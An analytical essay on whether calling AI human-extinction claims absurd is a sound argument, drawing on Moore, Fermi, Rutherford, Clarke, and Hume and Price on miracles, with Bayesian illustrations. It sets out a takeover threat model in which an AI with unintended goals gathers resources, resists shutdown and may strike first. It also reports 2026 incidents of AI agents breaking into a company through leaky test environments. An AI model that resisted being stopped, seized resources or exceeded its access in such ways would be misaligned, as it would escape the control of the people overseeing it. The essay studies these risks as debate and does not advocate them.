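# Whether dismissing AI extinction as absurd would also have dismissed nuclear weapons and engineered pandemics

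## What is being dismissed, and what kind of argument the dismissal is

The AI extinction claim is that advanced artificial intelligence could, with non-negligible probability, cause the death of all humans. Several leading computer scientists hold it, including Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, who shared the 2018 Turing Award for their work on deep learning, the neural-network technique behind today's AI systems. Many other people reject it, some because the conclusion itself strikes them as absurd. Defenders commonly reply that the same reaction would have led people to dismiss atomic bombs in 1933 and engineered pandemics (pandemics caused by a deliberately altered pathogen) before COVID-19. Critics usually answer that physicists had observed and measured the process behind the bomb before any bomb existed, whereas nobody has done the same for a process by which AI would kill everyone.

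### What the critics have said

The best-known dismissal comes from Yann LeCun, the third winner of that Turing Award. In June 2023 he called the idea of an existential threat from AI "preposterously ridiculous" (Taylor, 2023, *Almost half of CEOs fear A.I. could destroy humanity*). He was speaking to the BBC at a Paris event of Meta, then his employer, and he argued that the fear of an AI takeover is "a projection of human nature on machines" (Digital Trends, *AI 'godfather' says fears of existential threat are overblown*). In 2024 he told the Wall Street Journal that the threat was "complete B.S." (reported by TechSpot).

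LeCun's view had not softened by 1 October 2026, when Forlini (2026), in *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction*, wrote that LeCun was not worried "at all" about AI wiping out humanity. In the interview, however, the headline's "zero concerns" referred to the year's incidents with rogue AI agents, including the July break-in by OpenAI's agents at the AI company Hugging Face. LeCun blamed poor oversight and leaky test environments, and said the agents were "doing exactly what they've been asked to do".

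In September 2026, Jensen Huang, who runs the chip-maker Nvidia, rejected a warning from Jacob Coxon, a former researcher at OpenAI and Anthropic. Coxon had written that AI developers themselves "earnestly believe" their technology could wipe out humanity before the decade is over. Huang called such warnings "not grounded in science" and put the chance that the world would end in 2030 at 0%, according to CBS News' *Nvidia's Jensen Huang rejects AI extinction warnings as "doomsday narratives"*. Mint's *NVIDIA CEO Jensen Huang rejects 'AI will end the world' claim* quotes him more fully from the same interview, saying that the talk "makes no sense to me" and that the people behind it "must be doing it for ulterior reasons".

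People often make that last inference, from the oddness of a claim to the motives of those who make it. LeCun told Forlini that many people in AI safety "usually have an agenda to push". The same charge could be made against Nvidia, which is worth $5.3 trillion largely because it sells the chips that AI companies run on. The physicist Michael Nielsen (2025), in *ASI existential risk*, calls the explanation from self-interest "too glib" in both directions, because many of the worried have given up fortunes and the sceptics have more interest in staying alive than in getting rich. He attributes the disagreement to sincere differences in underlying assumptions. A person with a bad motive can still make a true claim, so motive can be set aside here.

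A dismissal from the conclusion rejects an argument because its conclusion seems too implausible, without first naming a false premise. Harsh words are not always a dismissal of this kind. In *No, Anderson Cooper, AI is not going to kill all humans*, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus (2026) wrote on 10 September of "absurd end-of-the-world fantasies", but he also listed what he does not accept. He does not believe that machines are trying to take over the world, at least at present or any time soon. He does not think they are superintelligent yet, though he presumes they will be eventually. And he has never seen anyone explain with any sophistication how motive and superintelligence together would lead to "the complete annihilation of the human species". A defender of the claim can answer Marcus only by supplying that missing step, as in an ordinary dispute about premises. LeCun's 2023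 remark combines an insult with a partial objection.

In *We're all going to die, but not from AI* (7 October 2026), Philip Ball argues that the real counter-argument is "not about the numbers or probabilities, but the framing", and that the AI industry has been allowed to set the terms of the debate. Someone could accept both claims and still not know how likely extinction is.

Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025) observe in *Examining popular arguments against AI existential risk* that scepticism about the risk has had little rigorous treatment despite heavy media coverage. They reconstruct three common arguments, which they call the Distraction Argument (talk of extinction draws attention away from present harms), the Argument from Human Frailty and the Checkpoints for Intervention Argument. They do not list separately the objection that AI extinction is too absurd to be true, although it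 is probably the one most people meet first.

### The claim and the usual argument for it

The usual argument that AI could cause human extinction runs roughly as follows. Developers will at some point build AI systems more capable than people at nearly everything. Such a system will pursue a goal that is not quite what its makers intended, for much the same reason that tax codes have loopholes. Whatever the goal, the system can achieve more of it with more resources and none of it once switched off, so it will tend to gather resources and resist being stopped. People stand in the way of both, and in a conflict with a more capable opponent they could lose and possibly all die. Tom Chivers gives a short version of this argument, including the tax-code comparison, in an essay for UnHerd. He adds, from game theory, that a system that does not trust people to leave it running may find it rational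 to strike first. The computer scientist Stuart Russell asked in an interview for NDTV's *Can AI Destroy Humanity?* how people can keep power forever over entities more powerful than themselves.

LeCun's comment on the July agents is an odd reassurance, because a system that does exactly what somebody asked, by means nobody wanted, is what the second step of the argument describes. He means that better engineering would have prevented the harm. That may be right, but it is a claim about how easy the problem is to fix.

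The AI extinction claim does not specify a date, but some of the people arguing for it do. Coxon wrote of the end of the decade, and Marcus quotes Evan Hubinger, a researcher at Anthropic, backing him with an estimate of more than 10% within the next ten years. Huang gave his 0% in response to Coxon's date, so a person could agree with Huang about 2030 and still accept the AI extinction claim.

The other is that the claim does not require a machine that turns on its makers. Nielsen thinks that many people find rogue AI implausible and have mistakenly dismissed the whole risk along with it. His own worry is about what artificial superintelligence (ASI, a system that outperforms people at virtually any cognitive task) would do for human users. It would speed up science, which may lead to a "recipe for ruin", a technology cheap and simple enough for a small group to use and deadly enough to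 end humanity or most of it. His example is a doomsday cult that asks an ASI to design a virus. Even if LeCun is right that people project their own nature onto machines, that does not weaken this scenario, because the wish to kill comes from the cult. Nielsen uses "existential risk" loosely, to include catastrophes that would kill hundreds of millions or billions of people but leave survivors, so part of his case is about something less than extinction.

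### The form of the dismissal

Written out in steps, the dismissal looks like this:

1. If the premises of the argument are all true, then AI could, with non-negligible probability, kill everyone.
2. That is absurd, and so it is false.
3. Therefore at least one of the premises is false.

The critic can conclude that some premise is false without saying which one. This is a respectable form of argument, though it can look like cheating. Its most famous user was the Cambridge philosopher G. E. Moore (1873–1958). Sceptics about knowledge begin from general principles about what knowing requires and conclude that nobody knows that any ordinary object exists. Moore replied that he did know that the thing in his hand was a pencil. He could not know this if the sceptics were right, so at least one of their principles was false. He counted four assumptions behind Bertrand Russell's scepticism and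 said he was more certain of the pencil than of any one of them, let alone all four together. Philosophers now call this pattern a Moorean shift. William Rowe used the name in a 1979 paper on the problem of evil, where he pointed out that a believer in God can use the shift against the argument from suffering.

The shift is valid, meaning that its conclusion must be true if its premises are. If a set of premises guarantees a conclusion, and that conclusion is false, then at least one of the premises must be false. The original argument relies on the same link between premises and conclusion, but moves from the truth of the premises to the truth of the conclusion. Anyone who accepts the link has to give up either a premise or the denial of the conclusion, and validity alone does not settle which. Moore proposed comparing the two and keeping whatever one has most reason to believe.

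This makes the argument depend entirely on step 2. Moore was certain about a pencil he could see and feel, whereas the critic of AI risk is certain that the chance of AI killing everyone, at any date and by any route, is negligible. That is a strong forecast, because it denies even the weak claim that the chance is not negligible. People disagree about when such a forecast deserves that much trust.

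Since the claim is about a probability, the shift also has a version in numbers. Let A₁ to A₄ stand for the four steps of the usual argument, stated flatly: the systems get built, their goals are not the intended ones, they seek resources and resist being stopped, and the conflict kills everyone. If the four together lead to extinction, extinction is at least as probable as the four together:

P(extinction) ≥ P(A₁) × P(A₂ given A₁) × P(A₃ given A₁, A₂) × P(A₄ given A₁, A₂, A₃)

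If a critic puts the left-hand side at one in a thousand at most, the product on the right can be no larger, so at least one of the four factors must be below about 0.18, since 0.18 to the fourth power is already slightly more than 0.001. The critic may decline to name the weak step, but is committed to there being one, or several that are each fairly doubtful. Someone who instead examines the steps and finds each an even bet, given the ones before it, arrives at one in sixteen, about 6%, and cannot also hold on to one in a thousand. (These figures are only illustrative.) The shift and the argument it opposes differ only in whether they start from the left-hand side or the right.

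### Three meanings of "absurd"

In his interview, Huang says that talk of extinction "makes no sense to me", that the chance of it is 0%, and that the warnings are "not grounded in science". People treat these as the single claim that AI extinction is "absurd", but different evidence is relevant to each.

Someone who says "Makes no sense to me" is reporting a feeling of strangeness, which the AI extinction claim certainly produces. Chivers concedes in UnHerd that the claim sounds like science fiction, that most people picture *The Terminator*, and that Arnold Schwarzenegger is hard to take seriously. Some advocates make it sound stranger. Stuart Russell told NDTV that superintelligent machines might "turn off the sun for a few days", or remove the oxygen from the atmosphere, which they would probably like because it would stop them rusting. A listener who laughs at this is reacting to an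 illustration and hasn't addressed the question of how to keep power over more powerful entities. If "absurd" means strange, the dispute is about how often people have had this feeling about things that turned out false, and how often about things that turned out true. The comparison with atomic bombs and pandemics mainly addresses this dispute.

A low prior probability is a different matter, because a claim can be unlikely without feeling strange. The prior is the probability a person gives a claim before looking at the argument for it. One way to set it is by the base rate, the share of comparable claims that turned out true. The odds after seeing evidence equal the prior odds multiplied by how many times likelier the evidence is if the claim is true than if it is false. Someone who starts at one in ten thousand and sees evidence a hundred times likelier if AI really is that dangerous ends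 up at about one in a hundred, which is still improbable but not negligible when the outcome is everyone's death. The two sides should then be arguing about which past claims are comparable and how strong the evidence is. No evidence could change a prior of exactly zero, since zero multiplied by anything is zero. Huang presumably meant "very small" rather than zero, and he was talking about 2030.

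The third meaning is conflict with well-supported knowledge. A patent examiner can reject plans for a perpetual motion machine without finding the mistake in the drawings, because the conservation of energy has survived every test. This is the Moorean shift at its strongest, and a critic who could do the same to the AI extinction claim would have more or less won, but the critic must say what the claim conflicts with. Some of the scenarios, such as switching off the sun, may fail this test, but no known law forbids the extinction of a species, including ours. "Not grounded in science" is a weaker complaint. It means that scientific support is missing, which is compatible with the claim being true, and the proper response is to look for the support and see how much there is.

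LeCun's "projection of human nature on machines" comes closest to the third meaning. It suggests that the urge to dominate comes from human nature and that machines have no reason to share it. That is an objection to the step in which an AI seeks resources and avoids being stopped. A defender would answer that this step requires no such urge, because doing both is useful whatever the AI's goal. They would then be arguing about a premise, not about whether the idea is absurd.

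### What people doubted about the atom and about pandemics

In the early 1930s physicists agreed that the atomic nucleus held a great deal of energy, but there was doubt about whether anyone could ever get more of it out than they put in. Ernest Rutherford, the leading experimenter of the day, dismissed the idea in 1933 as "moonshine". Frederick Soddy, a chemist who had worked with him, had been arguing since 1909 that the energy could be released on a scale that mattered for power or weapons.

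Doubts about engineered pandemics concern both biology and people. A sceptic may question whether a virus could spread like measles, kill like Ebola and pass between people who have no symptoms, since these traits are known to occur in nature only separately. Nielsen also imagines a sceptic asking whether anyone competent enough to make such a virus would want to end the world.

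## The reply that the same dismissal would have failed in 1933

According to the parity reply, nobody should trust the reaction that AI extinction is absurd, because the same reaction would have misled people about atomic bombs and engineered pandemics. The writers discussed below say little about pandemics and rely mostly on the nuclear case, often adding the invention of the aeroplane as a second example.

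### Szilard, Fermi and two morals

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who argue in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025) that superhuman AI would kill everyone, give one of the clearest versions of this reply. *When Leo Szilard Saw the Future*, an online supplement to the book, describes how the physicist Leo Szilard thought of the nuclear chain reaction, in which each reaction sets off at least one more, while crossing a London street in September 1933. When the physicist Isidor Rabi later asked Enrico Fermi about the idea, Fermi answered "Nuts!" Pressed to explain, he said he meant that the possibility was remote, about 10 percent. Rabi replied that 10 percent is not remote if it means that we may die of it, and Fermi reconsidered.

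Yudkowsky and Soares draw two morals. The first is that someone can sometimes realise that a technology is possible before everyone else does, and so know that a drastic change is coming. The second is that first intuitions about such changes are often a poor guide, even when they are a leading expert's. Yudkowsky and Soares reject a third moral, that we should worry about every remote possibility that might kill us, because a sufficiently remote one "would simply not be worth thinking about". So they still have to show by other means that AI extinction is not that remote. Fermi's 10 percent was an estimate about a nuclear chain reaction and does not carry over to AI.

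Yudkowsky and Soares complain that Fermi seems to have had no physical argument. They suspect that the idea just felt crazy to him, and remark that "reality is not arranged so as to prevent events with large consequences". Some people have defended him by suggesting he reasoned that the Earth had never blown up in a cascade of radioactivity, so perhaps such cascades could not happen. In a footnote, Yudkowsky and Soares answer that engineers can arrange atoms in ways that nature does not, which is a good reply on the physics. They add that people can always find arguments this plausible against things that are true. That is correct, but people can also find plausible arguments for things that are false, and a critic could say that the argument for AI extinction is one of these.

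It is also unclear how wrong Fermi was. Michael Aird (2020), in *Failures in technology forecasting*, points out that things with a 10 percent chance happen one time in ten, so a single case cannot show whether his estimate was bad. But anyone who heard only "Nuts!" would have been badly misled.

### Clarke's failures of nerve

The argument is older than the worry about AI. In *Profiles of the Future* (1962), the science-fiction writer Arthur C. Clarke collected confident statements by scientists that something was impossible. He used the term "failure of nerve" for cases where a forecaster has all the relevant facts but cannot see that they lead to an inescapable conclusion. In 1926, for example, Professor A. W. Bickerton calculated that a gram of matter needs 15,180 calories to escape the Earth's gravity, while a gram of nitroglycerine supplies fewer than 1,500. He concluded that shooting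 anything at the Moon was "basically impossible". His arithmetic was correct, but he had assumed that the explosive must escape too. Fuel can burn close to the Earth and pass its energy to a much smaller payload, as the rocket pioneers already knew.

Clarke discusses Rutherford separately, in the next chapter, on "failures of imagination", in which a forecaster reasons correctly from the known facts but does not allow for a vital fact that is still undiscovered. Nobody in 1933 knew of a nuclear reaction that would release more energy than it took to start and could set off more reactions like it. Clarke considers this kind of mistake "less blameworthy".

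If today's sceptic about AI resembles Bickerton, a defender of the AI extinction claim can point to existing facts that should change his mind. If he resembles Rutherford, he may be reasoning well from what people know, and the defender can add only that something unknown might turn up, which anyone can say for any claim. Rutherford is the most popular example in the parity reply, but by Clarke's own classification his is the case that reflects least badly on the dismisser.

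Clarke also records somebody making the parity reply in the 1930s. P. E. Cleator, the founder of the British Interplanetary Society, asked the readers of his 1935 book on rockets to remember that people had once thought heavier-than-air flight impossible. Richard van der Riet Woolley, reviewing the book in *Nature* in March 1936, answered that such an analogy "may be misleading" and dismissed the whole scheme as "essentially impracticable". He was still calling space travel "utter bilge" twenty years later, when he arrived in England as Astronomer Royal, the year before Sputnik. Woolley was wrong about rockets, but he was right that the analogy proved little. Space flight was possible because of the physics that Konstantin Tsiolkovsky, Robert Goddard and Hermann Oberth had worked out, and a person who knew that physics didn't need the comparison with aeroplanes.

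Clarke claimed more than his examples support. He wrote that "it is no argument against any project" to call it fantastic, because most of what had happened in the previous fifty years was fantastic. Yet he describes perpetual motion as a "wild-and-woolly dream", so he too was willing to dismiss some ideas outright.

### Yudkowsky's earlier versions

Yudkowsky first used the argument about AI against a different opponent. A draft of *Artificial Intelligence as a Positive and Negative Factor in Global Risk* (Yudkowsky, 2006) answers people who declare that nobody could ever build a reliably friendly AI. To say that something cannot be done, he wrote, is "an enormously strong statement", and he gave flying machines, useful nuclear energy and travel to the Moon as examples of things once called impossible. Such a statement covers every method anyone will ever think of, so one success refutes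 it. The chapter quotes Rutherford's "moonshine" remark elsewhere to illustrate how a process can achieve very little until it crosses a threshold and then jump.

The point applies to someone who rules out AI extinction, but it applies equally to anyone certain of doom, who has to rule out every way of making AI safe. Experts in the field have wrongly predicted success as well as failure, and Yudkowsky notes in the chapter that AI has a reputation for "making huge promises and then failing to deliver on them".

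By 2017 the reply was aimed at people who were sure that artificial general intelligence (AGI, a system with abilities as broad as a person's) was decades away. Yudkowsky's *There's No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence* (2017) cites Wilbur Wright, who told his brother in 1901 that men would not fly for fifty years and flew two years later. Aird points out that the source is a speech Wright gave in 1908, so the story may be a polished memory. Yudkowsky also cites Fermi, who in 1939 was 90 percent confident that uranium could not sustain a chain reaction.

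Yudkowsky argues in the essay that researchers judge how far off something is by how hard it would be with the tools they have now. In 1933 physicists split atoms by laboriously bombarding them with particles, and talk of getting power that way may have sounded to them like ignorance of how hard the job was. Not seeing how to do something feels the same whether the breakthrough is fifty years away or two, so the feeling is weak evidence of when it will come. This argument is better than the essay's anecdotes because it gives a reason to expect the same mistake again. But it concerns when AGI will arrive, and a person could accept it and still think that AGI will be harmless.

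### What a single mistake can prove

People who make the parity reply may be claiming any of three things. The strong claim is that history has refuted the dismissal. The middle claim is that a sense of absurdity is weak evidence about new technology. The weak claim is that anyone who dismisses the argument should object to a particular step in it. The lessons Yudkowsky and Soares draw from Fermi amount to the middle claim, and they make the weak one when they ask on "what physical argument" he answered "Nuts!" In conversation, people often move from these claims to the strong one because the story of Rutherford and Szilard is so satisfying.

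A single historical error refutes only the rule that whatever strikes an expert as absurd is false. Few people rely on that rule without exceptions, and dismissing AI extinction does not require it. The dismissal requires only the premise that AI extinction in particular is absurd and therefore false. The equivalent premise about atomic energy was wrong in 1933, but whether the premise about AI is also wrong is a separate question.

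One case can't establish that absurdity is weak evidence, because that depends on how often the feeling of absurdity misleads people. If people find nine in ten false claims absurd and three in ten true ones, then seeming absurd should cut a claim's odds to a third. Rutherford's error shows only that some true claims seem absurd. More examples like it add little, because the people who cite them went looking for mistakes, and, as Evans observes in *Not even wrong*, plenty of inventions that looked like useless toys never became anything else. Yudkowsky's explanation from present-day tools gives the middle claim some support that does not depend on counting cases. How much weight the feeling should still carry depends on the whole record of dismissed ideas.

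The weak claim holds up best, because one error is enough to show that an eminent person's confident denial can be false. When everyone's life is at stake, it seems fair to ask for the grounds of such a denial. The philosopher Toby Ord makes a similar point in *The Precipice* (2020), in a passage that Aird quotes. He writes that the denials of eminent scientists are a reason to be sceptical of a technology, "but not to bet our lives against it". Yudkowsky's 2017 essay describes one attempt to ask for grounds. He asked a panel of well-known AI researchers, most of whom agreed that AGI was very far off, to name the least impressive thing that they were very confident AI could not do within two years. After a silence, two of them gave tentative answers, one of which was a robot putting away the dishes without breaking them. Yudkowsky took the silence as a sign that the confident forecasts were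 not based on a model of progress.

Nobody has time to give reasons against every alarming claim, as a critic can object, so the demand for reasons needs some further condition, such as that many qualified people believe the claim. Many critics already meet the demand. Marcus has listed the premises he rejects, so the parity reply no longer applies to him. Rutherford also gave a reason. Physicists had to fire so many protons to hit one nucleus that they put in far more energy than they got out. He was still wrong about the future, so even a critic who fully meets the demand may be mistaken. Because he objected on the merits, his remark is a poor example of dismissing a claim for its conclusion alone. Fermi's first answer is a better example, if it really had no argument behind it.

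### From disagreement to fear

In an UnHerd essay, Tom Chivers asks what an educated layperson of the early 1930s, who knew some modern physics but could not check the experts, should have believed about atomic energy. Soddy and Rutherford disagreed about it, and H. G. Wells had already put nuclear bombs into a novel, so the idea was literally science fiction. A layperson could pick whichever expert agreed with what they already thought. Chivers argues that they should instead have been significantly uncertain, and that anyone uncertain whether a new technology could destroy the world "should probably be a bit scared". He thinks AI is in the same position now because qualified people disagree, with Hinton and Bengio on one side and LeCun on the other.

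Chivers's argument does not depend on Soddy having been right, because a layperson should have been uncertain in 1933 whatever happened in 1945. It therefore avoids judging a belief by its outcome. But he goes too far in saying that uncertainty is the appropriate response whenever two eminent experts disagree about their own subject. The astronomer Fred Hoyle rejected the Big Bang until his death in 2001, long after nearly every other cosmologist had accepted it, and a layperson had no reason to give both sides equal weight. The number of experts on each side matters, and so do their reasons. Expert opinion on AI extinction is much closer to an even split than opinion on the Big Bang was in Hoyle's later years.

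It is also less clear that AI extinction falls within the experts' own subject. Whether people could get net energy out of the nucleus was a question for nuclear physics. Hinton, Bengio and LeCun know as much as anyone about how neural networks learn, but the AI extinction claim also depends on how a conflict between people and a more capable system would end, and nobody has studied one. That may be a reason for more uncertainty, but the uncertainty would come from the lack of experts on such conflicts rather than from disagreement among experts.

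"Uncertain" can also describe very different probabilities. Suppose one expert puts the chance of extinction at 20%, another puts it at 0.01%, and a layperson trusts them equally. Averaging the two gives about 10%. Another common method, taking the geometric mean of the odds (0.25 and 0.0001), gives about 0.5%. Both methods are defensible, but the first result is about twenty times the second.

The step from uncertainty to fear is more defensible than this might suggest. With eight billion people alive, a 0.5% chance of extinction means 40 million expected deaths, which most people would find frightening. But even the expert who said 0.01% is committed to 800,000 expected deaths, and the same reasoning implies that almost any possibility of extinction, however far-fetched, deserves some fear. Yudkowsky and Soares avoid this implication by refusing to worry about sufficiently remote possibilities.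 Chivers has to do something similar, but then the layperson needs to know whether AI extinction is remote enough to ignore, and experts disagree about that.

Chivers thinks the most probable outcome is that "we don't all die" and that AI's effects are mostly for the better. But he says anyone sure that the threat is moonshine is overconfident. I think this modest conclusion is sound, though it doesn't settle what policy should follow. Chivers places himself nearer to Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, than to Yudkowsky. Amodei wants the law to require companies to disclose how they test their models. Yudkowsky called in 2023 for an indefinite moratorium, enforced if necessary by air strikes on data centres.

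### Why the reply gives no probability

Even if the parity reply succeeds completely, it only removes a reason for disbelief. Suppose someone's other evidence puts the odds of AI extinction at 1 to 100, but they cut those odds to 1 to 1,000 because the idea seemed absurd. If the reply persuades them to give absurdity no weight, they return to 1 to 100. Someone whose other evidence puts the odds at 1 to 1,000,000, and who made the same tenfold cut, returns to 1 to 1,000,000. Both now accept the reply, but their odds still differ by a factor of 10,000.

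The same reply could also defend fears that turned out to be baseless. People who worried that a particle collider might destroy the Earth could have cited Rutherford too, and physicists answered them with calculations. Yudkowsky himself writes in the 2006 chapter that a precise, confirmed model can put a tiny upper limit on the chance of a physics disaster, and that statistics can do something similar for asteroid strikes, but that neither is available for AI. He concludes that this makes AI catastrophes "more worrisome, not less". But without such a model or statistics, no one can prove either that the chance is tiny or that it is large.

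### The 2023 statement

In 2023 the Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit, published a one-sentence statement that uses the same comparison for a different purpose. The signatories, who included Hinton, Bengio and hundreds of other AI scientists, said that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be "a global priority", alongside "societal-scale risks such as pandemics and nuclear war". Yudkowsky and Soares open their book with the statement.

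The parity reply is about whether people were right to scoff at atomic bombs when the bombs were still hypothetical. The signatories compare AI with nuclear war and pandemics as they are today, when nobody doubts that both can happen, and ask for AI to get similar attention. Their sentence contains no argument, so it gives a person who finds AI extinction absurd no new reason to change their mind. Such a person would presumably find it absurd to give AI similar attention as well.

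The list of names is some evidence for Chivers's argument, because it shows that the worry is not confined to one or two Hoyle-like dissenters. It does not show what share of AI researchers agree, since those who disagreed did not sign. The ranking also does not imply that the three risks are equally probable. A government might reasonably give two dangers the same priority even if one is less likely, because the less likely one would be worse or because money would do more good against it. Someone who puts the chance of extinction from AI at 1% and someone who puts it at 50% could both sign the same sentence.

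## The case for trusting implausibility

A sceptic can grant that Rutherford was wrong about atomic energy and still dismiss claims that strike her as absurd, because a good rule can fail in a rare case and still be the right one to follow. A doctor who sends people with ordinary headaches home will, every few years, send home someone with a brain tumour. She will be wrong about that patient, but she would be a worse doctor if she ordered a scan for every headache, and pointing to the missed tumour doesn't show otherwise. The best defence of dismissing AI extinction relies on the same reasoning.

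### Hume's prince

In *Of Miracles* (1748), David Hume argued that people should weigh any report of an extraordinary event against their experience of how the world goes. The stranger the event, the better the witnesses have to be. In 1750 he added the example of an Indian prince who had never known cold weather and refused to believe the first accounts of frost. The prince was wrong, but Hume says that he "reasoned justly", because solid water was so unlike what he had seen that a few travellers' reports could not outweigh a lifetime of experience. John Locke had told an earlier version of the story, in which a king of Siam heard from the Dutch ambassador that water in Holland sometimes grew hard enough to carry an elephant, and concluded that the man was lying.

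Hume also advised caution because he thought people enjoy surprise and wonder, and that this pleasure makes them readier to believe an utterly astonishing story than a merely unlikely one. A modern sceptic who has noticed how many films are about the end of the world might suspect that the same pleasure helps to spread the AI extinction claim.

But Hume's defence of the prince doesn't go far enough to support the sceptic. In a later note, he pointed out that the people of Sumatra have always seen water flow but have never seen water in Muscovy in winter, and so "cannot reasonably be positive" about what happens to it there. On the evidence he had, the prince was right not to believe in ice, but he would have been wrong to feel sure that it didn't exist. Dismissing AI extinction because the conclusion seems absurd requires that kind of certainty.

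Hume did not think the end of the world was too strange for testimony to establish. He was most skeptical of miracles, which he defined as violations of the laws of nature. Even if every historian of England reported that Queen Elizabeth had come back from the dead and reigned for three more years, he would not believe it. But if writers in all languages agreed that the whole earth had gone dark for eight days in 1600, he thought philosophers should accept it and look for the cause, because many analogies make "the decay, corruption, and dissolution of nature" probable. By Hume's standard, then, AI extinction is more like the darkness than the resurrection, because strong evidence, though necessary, could establish it.

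### Price's answer

Richard Price, a nonconformist minister, arranged the publication of Thomas Bayes's essay on probability after Bayes died. He then used Bayes's mathematics against Hume in the fourth of his *Four Dissertations* (1767), which *The True Title of Bayes's Essay* (2013) describes as a direct probabilistic challenge to Hume's argument about miracles.

Price thought the king of Siam had made a mistake. Before arguing from experience, he wrote, we should make sure that the new case is like the old ones in every respect that matters, and the king had not considered that Holland is colder than Siam. Price imagined telling an ordinary man that people can bottle lightning and discharge it through their friends. The man would think Price was mad or lying, but a man who reasoned well would remember "how little a way his observations have reached" and ask how good the testimony was.

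This is a fair criticism of anyone who argues that no machine will threaten humanity because none ever has. The AI extinction claim is about machines at least as capable as people at most things, and that person has only seen machines that were less capable.

Price also argued that everyone believes wildly improbable reports and is right to do so. Before a lottery, the odds against any particular ticket coming up first are enormous, yet one line in a newspaper is enough to convince us that number 1500 did. He concluded that improbability alone does not weaken a witness's report, so if a witness is wrong one time in ten, the odds are nine to one that whatever he reports is true. Price said this holds even if the witness reports that someone reached in the dark into a heap of 99 white balls and one black ball and took out the black one.

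He was wrong about this. In a thousand draws, about ten balls would be black, and the witness would identify nine of them correctly. About 990 would be white, and he would mistake 99 of them for black. He would therefore report a black ball 108 times and be right nine times, or once in twelve. The lottery is different because a witness who misreads a ticket could name any of thousands of wrong numbers. He would rarely report 1500 by mistake, so when he does report it, he probably saw it.

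A report's credibility therefore depends on how often people make it when it is false. People have wrongly announced the end of the world many times, so a new announcement is more like the report of a black ball than the report of the lottery result. Price partly recognized this. He admitted that we would hesitate to believe that number 1 came up first, although it is no less likely than 1500, because people have a motive to invent surprising stories.

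He also overreached, which should worry anyone making the parity reply. He held that even a million repetitions of an event do not make it probable that the event will always happen. *The "Indian Prince" in Miracle Arguments of Hume and His Predecessors* (1998), which traces the example from Locke to Price, concludes that the defenders of miracles undermined their own case by using arguments more sceptical than Hume's. If experience counts for so little, we cannot use it to decide which witnesses to trust. Similarly, someone who says that absurdity should never count against a claim has lost the best reason for ignoring the man with the placard.

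### When a Moorean shift is rational

A person can rationally reject an argument by a Moorean shift when she is more confident that its conclusion is false than that all its premises are true. The philosopher Jean-Baptiste Guillon calls Moore's version of this the "greater certainty argument". The condition is easier to meet than it sounds, because premises that are each likely can be much less likely to all be true. If an argument has four steps, and each looks 90% likely given the ones before, the chance that all four are true is only about 66%. Someone who is 95% sure that AI will not kill everyone is therefore more confident of that than of the four steps together, even though each step seems strong to her.

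But she cannot keep both figures, since extinction must be at least as likely as the four steps together. One way to reconcile the two is to treat them as independent judgements and rule out the one impossible combination, in which the premises are all true and the conclusion is false. Let p be her confidence in the premises taken together and q her confidence that the conclusion is false. Her new probability for the conclusion is then

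(1 − q) / (1 − pq)

which in this case is 0.05 divided by about 0.377, or 13%. The probability that all the premises are true falls from 66% to about 9%. So the shift has worked, in the sense that she still thinks extinction unlikely and now thinks the argument probably has a flaw. But her probability of extinction has more than doubled. If she had started at 0.1% she would end at about 0.3%. The assumption of independence is debatable, since the same background beliefs may lie behind both judgements. Still, a sceptic who meets an argument in which she can find no fault, and whose estimate does not move at all, has probably not made the comparison.

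The source of her confidence also matters. Kelly (2005), in *Moorean Facts and Belief Revision, or Can the Skeptic Win?*, asks when a person may refuse to accept an argument that looks flawless to them, and when the refusal is "simply dogmatism". Unlike Moore's certainty about his pencil, her 95% has to rest on general experience of how alarming predictions turn out.

Philosophers also disagree about whether a Moorean shift should persuade anyone besides the person making it. McPherson explains in *Moorean Arguments and Moral Revisionism* that some, including Kelly, think Moore's arguments succeed at "offense", giving the sceptic about knowledge a reason to change his mind. Others think they work only at "defense", helping to justify what Moore already believed. On the second view, Jensen Huang might be entitled to his 0% estimate, but Geoffrey Hinton would have no reason to adopt it.

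A defender of the AI extinction claim can reply that a physicist in 1934 could have dismissed Szilard's argument in the same way. The physicist could have been more confident that nobody would ever make a nuclear bomb than that all of Szilard's assumptions would hold, especially since one of them required an element that nobody had found. He would have met the condition for rejecting the argument, but he would have been proved wrong within about a decade.

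The sceptic's best answer is to accept this. Whether the physicist had good grounds is a historical question, but if he did, he was like Hume's prince, who reasoned well and was mistaken. The sceptic can no longer say that meeting the condition makes her conclusion safe. The condition is a rule for reconciling beliefs a person already has. Finding out how often such confidence is justified requires counting the cases in which people had it.

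### The selection effect

Famous examples of wrongly dismissed claims are subject to a selection effect. People retell Rutherford's dismissal of atomic energy because he was wrong, but they rarely mention the physicists who correctly told inventors that their perpetual motion machines would not work. Anyone who collects only the famous mistakes will conclude that dismissing absurd claims is a terrible policy, whatever its actual error rate.

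Suppose, for illustration, that one in every 1,000 absurd-sounding claims of catastrophe is true. A person who dismisses all of them is wrong about one in 1,000. If every book on the subject repeats that mistake, dismissal could seem far less reliable than it is, but the next claim would still have a one in 1,000 chance of being true.

The defender can reply that AI extinction differs from the typical absurd-sounding claim because Hinton, Bengio and hundreds of other researchers take it seriously. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that 100 of 100,000 claims of catastrophe are true, and that experts seriously back 60% of the true claims and 3% of the false ones. They would then back 60 true claims and 2,997 false ones, so a claim with their backing would have about a 2% chance of being true. Someone who accepts that figure still thinks the claim is almost certainly false, but it is now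 about twenty times as likely as before, and she should at least want somebody to check it.

The result depends heavily on both invented figures:

| Share of such claims that are true | No weight to expert backing | Backing 20 times likelier if true | Backing 100 times likelier if true |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 | 0.01% | 0.2% | 1% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 0.1% | 2% | 9% |
| 1 in 100 | 1% | 17% | 50% |

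Nobody has measured either number. *Red teaming existential risk from AI*, a forum essay that favors the first column, suggests that a physician's reading of a scan deserves more weight than an eight-year-old's, but that their views on a coming apocalypse may deserve equal weight. That goes too far, because a machine-learning researcher can check at least some steps of the argument for AI extinction, such as whether training gives a system the goals its makers intended, and an eight-year-old cannot check any. The essay is closer to right about forecasts that reach beyond the next decade and need several assumptions to hold, where expertise helps much less. Hundreds of worried experts also shouldn't be counted as hundreds of independent opinions if they learned their worry from the same few books and from one another.

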